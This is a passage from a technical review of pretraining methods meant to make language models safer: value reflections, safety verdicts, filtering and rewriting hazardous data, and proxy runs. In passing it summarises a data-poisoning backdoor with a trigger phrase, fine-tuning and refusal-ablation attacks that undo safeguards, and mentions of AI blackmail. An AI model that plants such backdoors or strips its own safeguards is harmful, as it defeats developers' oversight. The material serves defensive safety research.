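The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the content of the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues repeated this stage with the same user messages but the original datasets' answers, which were unrelated to the constitution, the advantage disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding. Fine-tuning has to link the assistant to the character introduced in pretraining, and conversations written in another voice do not make that link. Changing only the marker that opens the assistant's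 answers had a much smaller effect.

Where binding worked, the model could use what it had learned in pretraining to fill gaps in the fine-tuning conversations. The team chose five articles of the constitution and, for each in turn, removed every fine-tuning example that cited it. The early model still cited the missing article, on average at 21 per cent of the usual rate. The ordinary model never did, because nothing in its training had mentioned it. This is direct evidence for the claim about coverage, since the early model applied principles that fine-tuning had not demonstrated.

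Increasing the share of safety conversations in fine-tuning did not make up for a late start. The team varied this share from zero to 60 per cent, and the two versions with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Safety conversations improved resistance to jailbreaks, but most of the gain came from the first 5 per cent.

### Testing whether early values last

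To see whether the effects persist, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but the two versions with early reflections kept their lead. However, compliance with a set of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

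In every version, adding 3,000 safety conversations to the chemistry data largely prevented both kinds of damage. Durability therefore matters mainly for models with downloadable weights, because the developer does not control their later training.

The team also removed the direction for refusal in the models' activations. Every version became easy to jailbreak, but the versions with early reflections still did best on the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Early training therefore seems to have changed the models' preferences as well as what they refuse. But preferring the better of two written options is a weak test of values. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave each option, partly because models this small tend to choose whichever option comes first. The models were too weak to be tested as agents. The study also didn't include reinforcement learning,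 and the team consider it an open question whether persona binding would survive it.

A smaller experiment provides some evidence that values and facts are best learned together. When the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the reflections without the harmful documents around them, it scored close to the ordinary model on the constitution questions. Third-person reflections and plain summaries also did little to raise that score, so the first-person voice seems to matter too.

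That experiment also suggests why midtraining gave poor results. The models had learned the documents long before, and in midtraining they saw the annotated versions again but learned only from the reflections. The learning rate also fell steadily throughout the stage, whereas in the maths experiments described earlier, late data worked best when the rate stayed at its peak for most of the period. Midtraining with fresh documents and a better schedule might have recovered some of the advantage of starting early.

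### Reflections that check the model's own text

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reflections to teach a model to stop when its own answer becomes harmful. The method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a short verdict after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. A small classifier with 600 million parameters judges the text either "safe" or "unsafe", and names the type of harm if it is unsafe. After an unsafe verdict, the team insert an end-of-text token to teach the model to stop there, but the rest of the document still follows. They add the same verdicts to the fine-tuning conversations, so the finished model judges its own answer as it writes.

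They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on 100 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary model and with SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues trained on filtered and rewritten text. All three refused almost every direct harmful request. The model with verdicts was the hardest to break by supplying the first words of a harmful answer or by adding an optimised attack string. It also kept more of its safety than the ordinary model after further fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data.

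They justify the method by arguing that a model can work out harmful knowledge from harmless text. To show this, they built an artificial world of drugs and effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about it. In this world, describing a drug's dangerous side effects counts as harmless, because a patient might need to know them, while naming a drug that would cause a given injury counts as harmful.

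The team removed every harmful statement from one model's training text but left the descriptions of side effects. The model could still work backwards from those descriptions to harmful answers. It gave them 31 per cent of the time when an attacker supplied the start of the answer, and 43 per cent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing the descriptions as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. When the team instead removed only the harmful statements and added verdicts to the remaining text, the rates were 8 and 2 per cent, and accuracy was 75 per cent.

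This is evidence that pretraining can teach a model a useful habit, but it doesn't show that the training has to start early, because Li, Tang and colleagues compared verdicts throughout pretraining with filtering and rewriting, not with verdicts added in midtraining. In Minder and colleagues' study, midtraining was enough for only one benefit, resistance to jailbreaks, so adding the verdicts in midtraining would be well worth trying. The method also uses extra compute each time the model answers, since it has to generate a verdict for roughly every 140 tokens of its answer.

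### Why late insertion sometimes does as well

Tice and colleagues got nearly the whole benefit of starting early by adding documents late, but in Minder and colleagues' study, adding reflections in midtraining gave none of that benefit on the dilemmas. Scale does not explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues used about two and a half times as much training compute, so if the advantage of starting early simply grew with scale, they should have found a larger advantage than Minder and colleagues did.

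Fine-tuning is a more likely explanation. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary conversations that had little connection with their documents. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary answers, the advantage of early insertion on the dilemmas disappeared too. The two studies may therefore agree that early insertion adds little when the later training is unrelated to the inserted material. No one has tested whether Tice and colleagues' early documents would have given an advantage if the conversations had been written to match them.

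The training material also differed. A synthetic story about an AI that accepts its own shutdown shows the intended behaviour in full, and a model can learn it from a short run of similar documents. A 53-token reflection on a web page about something else contains so little that the model has to infer a consistent character from millions of them, which may take most of pretraining. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tried both kinds of text early and late in the same model.

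Another possible reason is that the tests differed in how closely they resembled the training data. Tice and colleagues' questions closely resembled their documents, whereas the risk dilemmas covered situations that Minder and colleagues had not targeted. Late data might be enough for familiar situations but not for unfamiliar ones. This can be only part of the explanation, however, because late reflections also did little for the constitution questions, which were close to the training material.

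These results do not justify repeating pretraining for a developer who already has a finished model, because the largest advantage from starting early comes from a single set of runs, measured on multiple-choice questions before any reinforcement learning. The choice is much easier for a developer about to train a new base model, since adding the material from the start lengthens the run very little. The version with reflections at both stages was joint best on values and among the best at resisting jailbreaks, so there is a good case for including the material throughout pretraining and repeating it in midtraining. The developer should then write the fine-tuning conversations in the same voice.

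A small trial might not reveal the benefit. At 1.7 billion parameters, the early version scored only 4 points higher than the midtraining version on the dilemmas. A team that tested only at that size could reasonably have decided that starting early was not worth the effort.

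## Removing or rewriting harmful text before pretraining

Changing pretraining has a much clearer advantage for keeping a model from learning something than for giving it better values, where the advantage is uncertain. If the model has learned little about a subject, a user who gets past its refusals can get little information about that subject from it.

Removing knowledge from a trained model is harder than keeping it out. Unlearning methods fine-tune the model to handle text on the unwanted subject badly and other text as before. One method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such safeguards.

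Filtering probably works better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for changing its dispositions. A laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, which a developer can look for. Rudeness and deceit appear all over the web, and a model can imitate them without knowing rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that this explains why filtering has worked well against biological knowledge and less well against toxic text. The conjecture also fits Tice and colleagues' results, where removing text about AI reduced harmful choices much less than adding good examples did.

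### A filtering pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They started from a public collection of papers that accompanies WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The collection contains 24,453 papers on hazardous biology and 66,360 on general biology. Their filter works in three steps.

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. A language model had extracted the terms from the hazardous papers, and the team kept those that appeared mainly there. This search needs no graphics chips, and it clears 92 per cent of the pretraining documents.
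2. A small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads what the search has flagged. It scores each document in chunks, and the program discards the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.
3. The developer replaces the lost tokens, so that the filtered model trains on as much text as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues did this in pretraining by going slightly more than once through the remaining text. In one version of midtraining, they used documents that the search had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

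The second step, a classifier, is meant to keep harmless documents that the word search flags. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The search alone removed 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5 per cent.

Building the filter and running it on all the data took 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 per cent of the compute for one training run. About 70 per cent of those operations were for preparing labelled examples and training the classifier, which a developer does only once, however large the corpus. Screening the data took 0.25 per cent of the training run's compute.

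Filtering's share is larger when measured in GPU-hours. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 H100s. If it used all of them throughout, it took about 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with 15,600 for training one model. The word search runs on CPUs, so many of the GPUs may have been idle. Even at full use, filtering would cost only about $5,000 at Tice and colleagues' price per GPU-hour, and the filtered text can be used to train several models.

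### How well the filtered models stay ignorant

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different combinations of filters. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either biology test.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
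|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search | Word search | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search | Search and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Search and classifier | Search and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, so the team dropped 405 that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the version with hidden options, the evaluation program compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version, which suggests that part of their remaining score on the version with visible options came from test-taking tricks. Filtering did not reduce general ability. The apparent gains come mainly from one reading comprehension test and may be due to chance, since there was only one run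 per filter.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). For comparison, they also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

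One such attack took 17 hours on two chips, which costs about $60 at the price used earlier, so the cost of compute will not deter anyone, but the difficulty of getting good data might. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need more expertise than it took to produce WMDP.

Filtering does not help when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. An agent with a search tool can also fetch such text itself. O'Brien and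 colleagues argue that a person with the same tool could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for a capable model, which could explain a paper that the user would not understand alone.

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models and found a smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance* did. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a medium-sized model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 40 to 50 per cent of it when the questions came with answer options, and nearly all of it when they didn't. Chen and colleagues'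 unfiltered model scored so close to chance that their result is a weak guide to how filtering would affect a large model. They found no significant loss in prose, code, science or general knowledge.

### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard everything in them, even if a news story about a war includes only two sentences on a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents in their corpus, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, and 77 per cent of all documents contained at least one medical token.

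Labelling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret, such as "references to health and medical information". They found about 600 medical features in a 9-billion-parameter model. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. Doing this for the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on it. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

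Once the classifier has labelled the corpus, there are two ways to filter it. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them.

The classifier has two halves of about 224 million parameters each. By the compute rule, labelling a token takes about 8 per cent as many operations as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, and would take 0.2 per cent as many as training a 70-billion-parameter model on it.

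Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed a thirtieth of the compute used to train a model on filtered documents, and less than a seven-thousandth of the compute used to train one with token removal. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

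Prediction error falls slowly as compute rises, so the figure of 7,000 makes the change in ability seem larger than it was. The practical effect was still large. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of them, when asked whether lung cancer can be cured, recommended "regular lung cleaning". The models lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects.

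Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. At the largest model size, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to make the model match the unfiltered one as to undo RMU. The factor was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. The figure for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods.

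The trend with scale may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies. A capable model can also infer some of what a filter removed, as *Beyond Safe Data* showed using an artificial world of drugs and side effects. Rathi and Radford add that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give an output classifier more to detect.

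### Rewriting instead of removing

Deleting harmful pages also deletes history, news and warnings. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of this content by rewriting it. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5 and used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite unsafe pages as 100 billion tokens of lectures, podcasts and other formats that explain what is wrong. One page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned the worst pages, rated 4 or 5, into conversations in which someone declines a harmful request and explains why, then rewrote those conversations as short moral lessons in the style of educational websites.

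Attacks on the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model, SafeLM, succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for an ordinary model. SafeLM did as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks but refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The improvement in safety can't be credited to rewriting alone, because SafeLM also used the warning tags and SafeBeam decoding described earlier.

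Rewriting takes far more compute than filtering. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of what it takes to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Rating the text may have taken even more. One of Maini and colleagues' two raters was a 7-billion-parameter language model. If it read all 600 billion tokens that they filtered, rating took more compute than training SafeLM on that text would have. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this much computation by searching for words first. Rating would matter less to a large developer, since it would add only about 3 per cent to the compute for training a 70-billion-parameter model.

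Rewriting hazardous science papers to make them false has shown no convincing benefit over filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the papers, one with errors only an expert would notice and one with obvious nonsense, and mixed them into the midtraining data. The false papers often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

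### The case for keeping some bad data

A model trained without any toxic text may be bad at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for this reason that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to correct afterwards. The experiment trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text and a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The toxic share ranged from zero to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points. The highest share was deliberately excessive so that the range would include the best value.

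According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this study and Maini and colleagues' found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* themselves, it did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and a prompt containing a series of bad examples could still mislead it. Minder and colleagues' results also suggest that keeping some harmful text can help, because their reflections did little for a model's values without the harmful documents around them.

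If the argument also applied to knowledge, filtering out dangerous biology would make it harder to train a model to refuse questions on the subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse consumer health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

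Their explanation is that medical terms look unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so it only has to learn to refuse unfamiliar text. Toxic text consists of ordinary words, so a model cannot identify it that way. This would reconcile the two sets of results, and also predicts a drawback. Models trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach such a model to refuse one and discuss the other.

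### Filtering only in midtraining

Documents about good behaviour can work when a developer adds them late, but filtering has to start early. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and started loss masking at different points. Starting after 40 per cent of training made the filter about ten times less effective by their compute measure, and later starts were worse. In Tice and colleagues' runs, midtraining began after about 90 per cent of the tokens. A filter that started then could stop the model from learning more about the subject, but most of the knowledge would already be in the weights.

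O'Brien and colleagues filtered midtraining data only in models whose pretraining data they had also filtered. Varying the strictness of the midtraining filter made little difference to the models' knowledge, but there is still reason to filter at this stage. Almost a quarter of their midtraining mix was academic papers, and models retain data seen late in training well, so an unfiltered final stage could put back much of what the developer had removed.

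### The price of a mistake

Developers can test a classifier on labelled documents before pretraining, but they have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether the filter worked. Chen and colleagues compared their classifiers on synthetic documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96 out of 1, and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus was too expensive, so the team tried adding it as a second step after the small model.

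The two-step filter failed, as models pretrained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The small classifier produced the reduction reported above when used on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real web pages to show how the filter would work on them.

Finding such a fault in a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' takes 15,600 GPU-hours and five days. In the hypothetical large run described earlier, it would cost $154 million and take more than two months. When Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 blocked too much, the company could retrain the classifier in a few weeks without changing the model.

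Removing too much text costs less to fix than removing too little. If a filter removes too much, the developer can train the finished model on some of the missing text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker, and they suggest using it to make a more knowledgeable version for trusted users. If a filter removes too little, the developer has to repeat pretraining or fall back on refusals, unlearning and output filters.

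This favours strict filters. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than they needed to. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed more text. This made the model somewhat weaker in every subject, but using a larger model partly offset the loss. A developer that plans to release the weights has the most reason to accept this loss, because it cannot add an output filter later.

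## Using small runs to predict a large one

A mistake in the pretraining data shows up only after a model has trained on it, so developers usually test candidate data on small models before starting a large run. In these tests, called proxy runs, they train a small model on each option and rank the results. They then either assume that the ranking will hold at full size or extrapolate from runs at several sizes.

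Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the compute rule. That is about 0.5 per cent of the compute used to train Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, or roughly 105 GPU-hours instead of 20,000. A developer could compare ten datasets at this scale, with three random seeds each, using 16 per cent of the compute of one full run.

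The small run in this example has 20 tokens per parameter and the large one has 80. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, developers more often shrink the model and the data together and keep this ratio the same, so that the small model is neither under- nor overtrained for its size. At 80 tokens per parameter, the small run would take 2 per cent of the large run's compute.

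### How often small runs pick the winner

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably small runs can guide the choice of training data for a larger model. The researchers trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The datasets were large text collections and variants of them with different filtering, mixing and removal of duplicates. For every pair of datasets, the researchers checked whether the small models predicted which one would give the 1-billion-parameter model the better average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

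Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model in about 80 per cent of 300 pairs, using about 2 per cent of the compute. Guessing would be right half the time. About 60 of the predictions were wrong, though many of these probably involved datasets of similar quality, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

A developer can also train several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps, first predicting the loss L from the compute C, and then the accuracy from the loss:

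L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

Acc(L) = a ÷ (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The other constants come from fitting the curves to the small runs. The second curve is S-shaped because accuracy stays near chance until the loss is low enough, then rises and levels off.

Researchers tried eight versions of a method that fits trends to small models of several sizes and extends them to a larger one. None led to better choices of dataset than ranking models of a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The fitted trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

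Extrapolation has been more accurate at predicting how a single recipe will perform as it is scaled up. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. But it also cites several studies in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and a developer choosing data changes that mix.

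The reliability of a small run also depends on the benchmark. Rankings on an easy science test were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than rankings on some other tests. The way answers are scored can matter too. A small model can give the right answer a higher probability without yet choosing it, and counting right answers misses this improvement. When Magnusson and colleagues used that probability instead, their choices on two programming tests went from little better than guessing to about 80 per cent correct. The change made no difference on two maths tests.

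Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, give a way to choose the benchmark in advance:

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between any two models ÷ average score) ÷ (standard deviation over one model's last checkpoints ÷ its average score)

Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small-model scores identified the right dataset. Neither the gap nor the noise alone was a good predictor. The noise can be large. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run, scores on one science test ranged over 1.7 percentage points. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between seeds, so a developer can roughly estimate seed noise without training extra models. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints made predictions more accurate.

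Loss on general text is not a safe alternative. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which ranks the same 25 datasets, reports that this loss correlates poorly with later benchmark results. It proposes measuring small models in other ways that do not require running the benchmarks.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset when training models of a given size. Wang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a developer will tune the settings of the large run to whichever dataset it chooses. They compared 23 datasets and tuned the larger models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each. This took more than 20,000 training runs, with models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

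They found that small changes to the learning rate could reverse a ranking. In one case they trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a web collection, and on a version of it with more of the repetitive text removed. DCLM did better at the lower of two ordinary learning rates, and the less repetitive version did better at the slightly higher one. A developer who tried only one rate would not have known that the result depended on it.

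Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They compared dataset rankings from small and large models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. At standard learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75 for all three families of small model. With a rate thirty times lower, the correlation between the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model and the tuned 1-billion-parameter model was above 0.95, and results varied less between random seeds.

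Their explanation considers a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss on test text by approximately

−η × a + (η² ÷ 2) × b

Here a measures how closely the weight update from the training data aligns with the direction that would lower the test loss. The curvature, b, measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer.

Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and b = 400, and another has a = 0.8 and b = 100. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the b terms hardly matter, and the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.000098 compared with 0.00008. At a rate of 0.002, the second lowers it more, by 0.0014 compared with 0.0012. The order changes at η = 2 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ (400 − 100), or about 0.0013, where both datasets lower the loss equally.

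At a tiny learning rate, the ranking depends almost entirely on *a*, which reflects how similar the training text is to the test text. Wang and colleagues expect that similarity to rank datasets in much the same order for small and large models. They prove a version of this for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. For real language models, the argument explains why a low rate removes one source of distortion, but the evidence that the resulting ranking matches that of a tuned large model is experimental.

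That evidence stops at 1 billion parameters, as Magnusson and colleagues' does. The hypothetical large run of 10²⁶ operations would use more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest run in *DataDecide*. Wang and colleagues also covered only training that goes through the data once in random order. They leave repeated data and planned data orders to future work, so they have not shown that their method works for choosing between early and late insertion.

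Small runs can be misleading about how often to repeat data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a small dataset. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters, but a loss 0.139 higher in one with 80 million. A ranking reverses if the gap between two options is smaller than the extra improvement the trailing option gets from the increase in size. A wide gap in a small run is therefore better evidence than a narrow one, even if both are consistent across seeds.

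### Annealing runs as a test of one source

A developer can test whether a single source is worth adding without pretraining even a small model from scratch. They can take a partly trained model, add the source to its training data, and lower the learning rate to zero over a short run. Data seen late in training has a large effect on the finished model, so even a small source can make a measurable difference.

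*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested new data sources. The developers took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, with 30 per cent of the text coming from the new source and the rest from the usual mix. They found this more efficient than fitting a scaling law for each small dataset. By the compute rule, each test takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 8 per cent of Tice and colleagues' full run.

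Shorter runs use much less compute. Ettinger and colleagues tested single sources for Olmo 3 over 5 to 10 billion tokens, which takes roughly 180 to 360 GPU-hours at the 7-billion-parameter model's original training speed. Different groups could work on different sources at the same time. The full-length trials described earlier then tested whether the best sources still helped when combined.

A single short run can still mispredict a longer one, because a data source may improve the model quickly and then add little. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) therefore used runs of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, each with about 10 per cent of the new source and 90 per cent replay. The researchers compared the results with training on replay alone and plotted the gain against compute, including the compute for preparing the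 data. The six runs total 147 billion tokens, so this method suits an expensive source better than a cheap one.

An annealing run is a short version of inserting documents late in training, so it doesn't directly test the effect of including them from the start of pretraining. On the dilemmas, for example, an annealing run would have shown no benefit from Minder and colleagues' reflections, which helped there only when they were present from the start.

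### From loss to behaviour

Most of this evidence concerns loss and benchmark scores. Predicting behaviour is harder, partly because a small model may not be able to show the behaviour at all. A 1-billion-parameter model cannot run a company's email account, so its blackmail rate will be close to zero whatever text it was trained on. König and colleagues point out that researchers cannot study a behaviour in models too small for it to emerge. They add that small runs alone can't establish that a result carries over to a large one, so researchers have to check it at the larger size.

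Minder and colleagues checked, on a modest scale, how well a smaller trial predicted a larger one. The smaller trial used 11 per cent of the larger one's compute. It predicted the larger trial's results well on the constitution questions and the jailbreak tests, but gave little indication of the early version's large lead on the dilemmas.

Measuring probabilities instead of choices can help here too, but asking a model about blackmail still doesn't test how it would act as an agent. Training at a low learning rate, as Wang and colleagues do, is also unlikely to help. A model trained that way learns too slowly to be useful for anything except comparing datasets, so it would probably be a poor subject for a behavioural test.

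Later training can also change a result. Tice and colleagues trained a model with extra documents about misbehaving AI, and its ranking against the ordinary model reversed after later training. A proxy run that stopped at the base model would therefore have given the wrong ranking. The benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI also carried over only partly to OpenAI's larger model.

Some researchers save compute by fine-tuning a finished model on documents meant to change its behaviour, as a stand-in for pretraining on them. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research of how this can mislead. To test whether a model will reveal private text, researchers often fine-tune it on that text for several passes. In pretraining, a model typically sees the text once and forgets much of it, so these experiments overestimate how much it would leak. Fine-tuning on behavioural documents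 could exaggerate the effect of including them in pretraining for the same reason.

### Number of documents or share of the data

When a small trial succeeds, the developer has to decide how many documents the large run needs. Suppose the documents make up 1 per cent of a 20-billion-token trial, or 200 million tokens. Keeping the same share in a 15-trillion-token run would take 150 billion tokens. At the price Tice and colleagues paid, that would cost $75,000, compared with $100 for reusing the original 200 million tokens.

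Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a case where the effect depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data. They added documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three seeds for each combination of settings. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

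In a separate experiment that resumed training from an existing checkpoint, the model needed more of the documents to learn the behaviour when many of them were packed into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of training steps containing such documents may matter. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the effect, so a constant number of documents may be enough to teach a behaviour but not to preserve it.

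*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) suggests, however, that small runs can give wrong predictions about factual knowledge. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever lowers the total loss most. If a fact-filled dataset makes up too small a share of the text, using capacity on other text lowers the loss more, and the model learns almost nothing from the dataset. Above a certain share, learning improves abruptly. This threshold is higher for smaller models, so a small trial can show no benefit from a dataset that would help a large model.

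A trigger phrase is one simple association that ordinary text does not contradict, while a collection of facts needs much more capacity. Honesty fits neither description well, because a model may already know what honest conduct is, but ordinary text contains many examples of dishonesty, and more of them as the run grows. Nobody has yet shown whether the effect of documents about good conduct depends on their number or on their share of the training data. A developer can find out by training models of two sizes, once with the same number of documents and once with the same share, and checking which gives the more similar effect across the two sizes.

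### How many questions and seeds

Even a real improvement may be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an ordinary small model chooses the harmful action on 10 per cent of 1,000 questions and a model trained on new documents does so on 7 per cent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points. The fall of 3 points is about 2.4 standard errors, and a chance difference that large in either direction would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

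This calculation treats the two models as fixed and counts only the variation from the choice of questions. If the developer trained both again with different seeds, the rates would change. Magnusson and colleagues found that the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy between seeds could be as high as 2 points in their 1-billion-parameter models. If the developer trains each version with n seeds and the standard deviation between seeds is s, the quantity under the square root grows by 2s² ÷ n. The table applies this to the fall from 10 to 7 per cent.

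| Standard deviation between seeds | Standard errors with one seed each | Seeds per version for two standard errors, 1,000 questions | The same, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 1.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 points | 1.0 | 12 | 4 |

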